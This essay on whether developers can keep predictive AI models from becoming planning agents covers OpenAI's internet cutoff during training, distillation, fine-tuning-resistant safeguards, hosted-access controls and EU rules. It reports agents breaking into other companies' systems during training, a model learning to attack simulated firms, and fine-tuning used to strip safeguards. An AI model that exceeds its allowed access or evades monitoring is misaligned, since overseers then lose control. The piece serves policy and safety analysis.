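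Withholding affordances from a trained agent is therefore harder than it sounds, because any service the agent can reach may turn out to be an affordance. Training also gives a model many chances to find one. If one attempt in a million led to a way out, a run of 5.3 million answers, as long as R1-Zero's, would produce about five escapes. A predictor that only returns probabilities makes no such attempts, which is an advantage of leaving out the planner.

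OpenAI resumed training on these terms:

- The models still have browsers, computer-use tools and places to run code, but none of these connects to the live internet. Agents may communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has authorized.
- This will continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company didn't describe what those improvements would be.
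- Large-scale attacks by its own agents are now part of the evidence OpenAI uses to decide whether training can go ahead.

Outsiders have confirmed little of this. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also did not physically disconnect its data centres, which would have been the strictest option. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said this would mean stationing research teams at data centres around the world, and he doubted the extra security would be worth the expense, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

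OpenAI's rule also reverses Karnofsky's proposal, under which developers could make a tool as intelligent as they liked, but it would have no means of acting once people used it. OpenAI's models practise acting on a copy of the web so that, after release, they can run products such as Dots, an agent that browses the real web and uses applications for its owner.

### What rivals and governments did

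OpenAI's rivals kept going, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August announcement with Meta's acceleration. During the 11 days in September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*. These releases show that OpenAI was giving up time that its competitors were using, although neither company could have rushed out a model in response, since building one takes months. Anthropic had also just been through a pause of its own.

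Anthropic also began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet, about two weeks before OpenAI's October announcement, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*.

Both companies said they wanted a joint slowdown. At a staff meeting in September, Sam Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Anthropic said in an August post that it was already making decisions about its own pace, but that pacing the whole field would need governments and some means of verification. In February, it had withdrawn its promise to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control.

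The US government took little part. After the August delay, a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans, so the government was told of a decision OpenAI had already made. Fraza's *OpenAI призупинила тестування штучного інтелекту через нові ризики* reports that about a week before OpenAI's post of 18 August, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause in developing the most powerful models. OpenAI could stop and start again without the Senate's approval.

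### Restraint under pressure, or a short stop for repairs

OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while its rivals were free to continue, and stopped again within weeks of restarting. In the spring, Anthropic froze its training environments for about a month to repair them and, separately, postponed most new product features to improve its security. These decisions are evidence against the claim that competition makes such restraint impossible.

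OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, which is short compared with the pace of the field. METR measured time horizons doubling every 131 days. At that rate, a developer that made no progress for 25 days would have models with horizons about 12 percent shorter than otherwise. OpenAI probably lost less than that, because the August pause covered only part of its training.

Visible accidents prompted most of the pauses, and in every case the company that paused also decided when it was safe to resume. Withholding a planner from a general predictor would require much more restraint, because the developer would have to start before anything had gone wrong and continue with no set end date.

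The ban on live internet access during training is the restriction most likely to last. OpenAI found a good substitute in a stored copy of the web, which it is betting will teach a model to browse nearly as well as the live web. Customers never see the difference. A company that withheld the planner would have no such substitute, because customers of an agent are paying for the planning.

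## Whether one developer can stop others adding a planner

OpenAI could cut its agents off from the internet because it ran them on its own computers. A developer that releases a predictor gives up some of that control, and how much depends on the form of the release. The table shows how other people could still add a planner under each of four forms.

| What the developer releases | Action queries | Best-of-n sampling | Scaffold | Fine-tuning | What the developer can still do |
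|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable parameters | Open | Open | Open | Open | Nothing, once someone has a copy |
| A hosted model that customers can fine-tune | Open | Open | Open | Open, but the developer sees the training data | Refuse the data, close the account |
| A hosted model that returns only text | Open | Open | Open | Only of another model, on the text it returns | Watch for patterns, close the account |
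| A restricted service that returns only probabilities | Questions about results only | Open, with plans from another model | Open, if another program proposes the actions | Only of another model, on the answers | Refuse or limit questions, close the account |

Offering a text-only service instead of downloadable parameters partly closes only one of the four routes. The developer mainly gains the ability to monitor its customers and cut off their access.

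### Downloadable models that resist fine-tuning

A licence can forbid people to fine-tune an open-weight model, but the developer cannot tell whether they do. Any technical protection has to be in the parameters. Researchers have tried two ways of putting it there, mostly to keep models from helping with weapons rather than from planning.

One approach is to train the model against simulated attempts to remove a safeguard, adjusting its parameters until those attempts stop working. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported safeguards that lasted through hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined defences of this kind and found that their durability is easy to overestimate, because a defence could hold in one version of a test and fail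 in another that differed only in small details.

Anyone who downloads the model also has an advantage that better testing won't remove. They can keep trying in private to get past its safeguards, while the developer publishes it only once. If a safeguard held against 95 percent of fine-tuning attempts, and the attempts were independent, someone who made 20 would have a 64 percent chance of getting past it at least once.

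The second approach leaves the dangerous material out of the training data, so there is nothing to uncover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. They could still use the information when somebody put it in the prompt.

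Filtering works much better for a narrow subject like this one than for planning. Planning turns up in memoirs, repair guides, emails and the published games of chess masters. A filter that removed every account of people pursuing goals would also remove most of what a general predictor needs to know about people. The tests were also small compared with the training that produces a good problem solver. Even if R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers had averaged only 1,000 tokens, they would have totaled 5.3 billion tokens, about 18 times as many as in the largest test.

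Making a model impossible to fine-tune would not stop others from adding a planner with a scaffold and a scorer, because these can use the model's answers without changing its parameters.

### What a host can see

A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service trains the model on its own machines and keeps the parameters. It can read the examples that customers upload, which is easy enough with a file of 1,000 worked solutions like the one behind s1. Deciding what to refuse is harder. A shop that wants a model to handle refunds may upload records of what its staff thought, what they did and what happened next. These ordinary business records have the same form as the transcripts that made Google's smaller models better at acting in the ReAct loop. A developer that wanted to keep its model a pure predictor would have to turn away many customers who mean no harm.

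Customers of a text-only service can't alter the model, so the host has to rely on monitoring and on its terms of use, a contract whose usual penalty for a breach is loss of the account. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that, since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, breaking a website's terms is generally not enough to violate the main American law against computer hacking. Using false accounts to get back in after the host has cut off access might be enough. He is writing about customers who copy a model, but the same reasoning seems to apply to a clause banning agents.

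A different weakness of monitoring is that the host sees the questions but not how the customer uses the answers. A planner that compares 100 possible prices for a product sends 100 similar questions, and so does an analyst drawing a graph of demand against price. A scaffold is easier to recognize, since each request contains the history of earlier commands and their results. But companies that sell access to agents want this traffic, so a host that searched for forbidden planners this way would flag its best customers.

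### Cursor and what a host can withdraw

The clearest recent case of a host using its power to withdraw access involves Cursor, a coding tool that runs several companies' models in a scaffold for writing software. On 14 August 2026, SpaceX, which by then owned Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its \$60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX it meant to end the contract that let Cursor's users choose OpenAI's models.

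OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains why OpenAI moved to cancel its contract with Cursor. OpenAI did not trust SpaceX to follow its terms of use, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel only within a limited time after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the end date, the longest notice the contract provided for, and said that Cursor would get none of its future models before then.

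OpenAI's decision to end Cursor's access to its models would have restricted Cursor less than it seemed to, because the scaffold would have kept working with other predictors. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, users could still have reached OpenAI's models by entering their own account keys in Cursor or by going through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. Cursor's chief executive said that OpenAI's models handled about 5 percent of Cursor's traffic. AI Central's *Access Revoked* adds that Anthropic promised on the same day to provide more computing for its own models in Cursor.

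OpenAI let the November deadline pass without cutting off access and then signed a new agreement, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The tool, renamed Grok Build, will offer the GPT-6 models, including Astra, under stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. So the threat of withdrawal probably won OpenAI better terms.

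Anthropic has used the same power. AI Central reports that Anthropic restricted the access of another coding tool, Windsurf, in June 2025, when OpenAI was said to be considering buying the company. Two months later, Anthropic cut off OpenAI, whose staff had used Claude for internal comparisons before a major launch. In all of these cases, the host objected to who the customer was or to the customer's use of the model to help a competitor, not to customers building agents. Hosts have shown that they can cut off a known company at a few months' notice, but they have much less experience of stopping thousands of strangers from doing something in private.

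### A service that returns only probabilities

A host could go further and answer only questions of fact, and only with numbers, as LawZero has suggested. Users could still compare actions one question at a time, so the host might also limit the number of questions.

A daily limit on questions would block some planners but not others. The agent that Veness and colleagues built queried its predictor 125,000 times before a single move in the tiger game. At 1,000 questions a day, that move would take more than four months. But the chess transformer of Ruoss and colleagues only estimated winning chances, and it needed about 30 estimates to choose a move. A 40-move game would take about 1,200 questions, so a user limited to 1,000 a day could still get a game of grandmaster-level chess every day or two. Choosing the best of 100 business plans would take 100 questions, a tenth of the daily limit.

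A lower limit, such as five questions a day, would make the service nearly useless to a planner, but it would also make it much less useful to a hospital. The developer could instead decide who may ask. Vetting works best with a small number of institutions that have something to lose by misusing the service, so this form of release gives the developer the most control but the smallest market.

### Distillation

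A customer who can't alter a model may be able to copy it through *distillation*, which means training a new model on the original's outputs. Sokhansanj explains that distillation originally meant training a small model on a larger model's probabilities for every possible output, rather than only on the correct answer. Developers now also use the word for training on a stronger model's written answers, or for using that model to grade the new one's attempts.

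Probabilities are better than written forecasts for training a copy of a predictor, which matters for the most restricted form of release. Suppose a predictor gives a 70 percent chance of rain. Someone who could only have it write forecasts and count how many mention rain would need about 2,100 of them to estimate that figure to within about 1 percentage point. A service that returns probabilities gives the figure in one answer. The copy would also lack the original's filter.

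In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China.

| Developer | Exchanges | What the developer was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading answers against a list of criteria |
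| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Planning and tool use, coding, agents that operate a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |

They mostly sought the ability to plan and act, and DeepSeek also used Claude as the scorer for reinforcement learning. Nobody can get much of this from a pure predictor, since its developer never trained it to act. But anyone can get it from a company that sells an agent, and use it to train their own predictor. One developer's decision to withhold the planner therefore protects much less when other developers sell theirs.

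Monitoring is also hard. The 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts, which shared payment methods and timing and sent thousands of variations of the same prompt. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

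It isn't clear how much the copying helped. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports the export controls that it says distillation undermines, and it published its conclusions but not the underlying records. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek, which had by far the fewest exchanges, makes some of the strongest Chinese models. He also cites Musk's testimony that AI companies generally distill one another's models, and argues that governments should find out how much distillation contributes before writing new laws on it.

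DeepSeek's low count of 150,000 exchanges is only weak evidence that copying matters little, because it is still 150 times the number of worked solutions used to train s1. But s1 learned only to solve contest problems, and nobody has shown that a few hundred thousand exchanges can teach a base model to run a long project.

Sokhansanj finds no evidence that the distillers obtained the models' full reasoning, which companies usually hide from customers. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. This reconstruction may differ from the reasoning Claude actually used, but a new model can still learn from it.

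### How soon rivals catch up

Rivals can also build capable models. In May, Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones on its index of general capability. It found that open models had been four months, or 8 points, behind on average since January. The gap looks larger in points than in months, since Epoch likens 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. When the leading models have just improved quickly, a lag measured in months looks short.

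Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI's findings page, *Open-weight models*, lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October 2026 and one of about seven months in working out how to assemble furniture from photographs. The forum post *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, because closed models hold a larger lead on private tests. If so, the true lag in May may have been closer to eight months than four.

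METR found that the length of task models can complete doubles every 131 days. At that rate, a four-month lag is a little under one doubling, and an eight-month lag is almost two. If open models lag by a similar amount on METR's measure, the best open model should manage tasks roughly a quarter to a half as long as the best closed model can.

A developer that withheld its planner would gain at most about that much time, and perhaps less, because people can combine models. The strongest open-weight models can already plan and act. Epoch reports that one of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about \$1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Someone with that model already has a planner, so a more careful developer's better predictor would be useful to them even if it could only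 make forecasts.

The lag does matter for predictors that are far ahead in one respect. For example, if a developer built a world model of the chemistry of living cells that nobody else could match, an open agent would be no substitute for it, and controlling access to it would be very valuable.

### The European Union's rule on modified models

A law could make whoever adds the planner responsible for the result. One part of the EU's AI Act comes close to this. It puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, and the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on when someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider. Under the general test, quoted by PYMNTS, this happens only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

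According to Freshfields, a law firm, the Commission assumes a significant change when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. When the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations if the model poses systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ if it doesn't. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by another law firm, adds that a modifier's duties cover only the modification, and that the rule doesn't apply to the original developer, whose own later training counts as part of the same model.

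Most ways of adding a planner would not meet this test.

- *Action queries, sampling and scaffolds* involve no training, so they use none of the computing that the rule counts.
- *Fine-tuning for reasoning* usually falls far below a third. All of DeepSeek's training for R1 took about 5 percent as many chip-hours as the model underneath it, and MiniMax's took perhaps a fifth.
- *Long reinforcement learning on real work* could pass a third, if another company did it to a model it had downloaded. When the original developer does it, the rule doesn't apply.

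Oddly, the fallback figures can set a much lower limit for an undocumented model than for a documented one of the same size. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train. Someone who modified a model of that size, and knew the figure, could use up to a third of that amount without becoming a provider. If they couldn't find or estimate the figure, they would become a provider after using about 2.5 percent of that limit, as long as the model counted as free of systemic risk. The compute used to fine-tune R1 itself would fall between the two limits.

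A regulator could argue that computing isn't the only test, since a planner that needs little computing may greatly change a model's capabilities. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026) lists autonomy, access to tools and the possibility of removing safeguards among the things that can affect systemic risk under the Act. Freshfields describes the one-third threshold as creating an assumption, which leaves some room for the rules to apply below it. But The Stack reports that modifiers come under the rules only above the threshold, and quotes a Commission spokesperson who said that companies making small changes should not be "unduly burdened". So adding a planner would currently rarely make anyone a provider. The guidelines may have been revised, since Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, dates them to 18 July 2026, but that date could also be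 a mistake for 2025.

Anyone who builds a scaffold is still subject to the Act's rules for AI *systems*, which depend on the system's purpose. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) summarizes the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, which would treat an agent made of several linked parts as one system so that nobody could avoid the rules by splitting it up. An agent that chooses among job applicants would count as high-risk, while one that writes software or trades shares for its owner generally wouldn't. Having a person approve each decision wouldn't change the classification, so Karnofsky's tool and the agent he wanted to avoid would fall into the same category. The rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

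The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce the duties on providers since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### The planning overhang

Some people argue that if withholding planners worked for a while, leaving the world with excellent predictors but only poor agents, the first good agents would be more dangerous. They call this a *planning overhang*, after the older idea of a hardware overhang, in which computing power builds up unused until somebody finds a program that can exploit it.

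People once expected early AI agents to be bad at everything, so their failures would be small, and people would learn from those failures as the agents slowly improved. The argument is that if predictors improve first, early agents won't need to be good at forecasting or planning, because they can ask a system that is. The first program with a harmful goal would then start with far more ability than its own training gave it.

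People can use the same predictors, but agents gain more from them. Suppose skill at planning runs from 0 to 100, a person scores 60, and an agent with no help scores 20. A predictor that plans at level 60 adds nothing for the person but raises the agent's score by 40 points. Improvements beyond 60 help both equally. Improving predictors up to the human level would therefore mostly help future agents, and some who accept this argument conclude that developers should build agents sooner and hold back the predictors.

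One reply is that the argument works only if a planner is both easy and hard to add. If it is easy, somebody will add one to each new predictor as soon as it appears, and no overhang will build up. This is roughly what has happened since 2023, when GPT-4 was released and people put it into Auto-GPT, which failed. If it is hard, whoever adds one will need money and time, and others may notice. A large overhang requires a long period in which nobody manages to add a planner, followed by a sudden discovery or a developer abandoning its restraint.

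The leading laboratories could agree to sell only predictors and keep to it for five years before one of them broke the agreement. That laboratory's first agent would then draw on five years of progress in prediction. The agreement would therefore have to cover how it ends as well as how it begins.

Hurrying the development of agents brings the danger forward to make it smaller, and it relies on people learning from the early failures. Events in 2026 give some evidence that they can, since OpenAI and Anthropic changed their training and monitoring after moderately capable agents broke into other companies' systems. But Anthropic's experiment, in which a model learned to attack simulated companies from flawed training tasks, suggests that rushed training can also create the tendencies people are trying to find and fix. Drexler accepts that dangerous agents may appear fairly easily. He would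 rather have strong, manageable systems already in place to counter them, which is an argument for building predictors early.

The other reply is that if no single developer can stop the rest, the rules have to bind all of them. Bengio and colleagues reached this conclusion about Scientist AI. The four forms of release suggest that a law could control some planners but not others. An inspector couldn't detect a scaffold on a private computer. Large-scale reinforcement learning on long tasks is easier to detect because it takes hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks, in buildings that draw a lot of power. Governments could license those runs, require hosts to know who their customers are, and decide which predictors developers may publish for download. These rules would restrict the planners that take the most compute to build, which also do best on long tasks, but not those that take little.

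American lawmakers have begun with the narrower problem of foreign companies distilling American models. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would allow sanctions against companies that do this. Sokhansanj doubts that sanctions would do much to stop the copying, and prefers rules that help companies share information about fraudulent accounts.

National laws would also miss many of the developers that matter most. Z.ai and Moonshot, which make some of the strongest open-weight models, are Chinese, and anyone can download what they publish. A ban on agents in the United States or Europe would bind the companies that are ahead but not those a few months behind. That is the main argument for a treaty. It would have to include China, and its inspectors would have to be able to tell a training run for an agent from one for a predictor.
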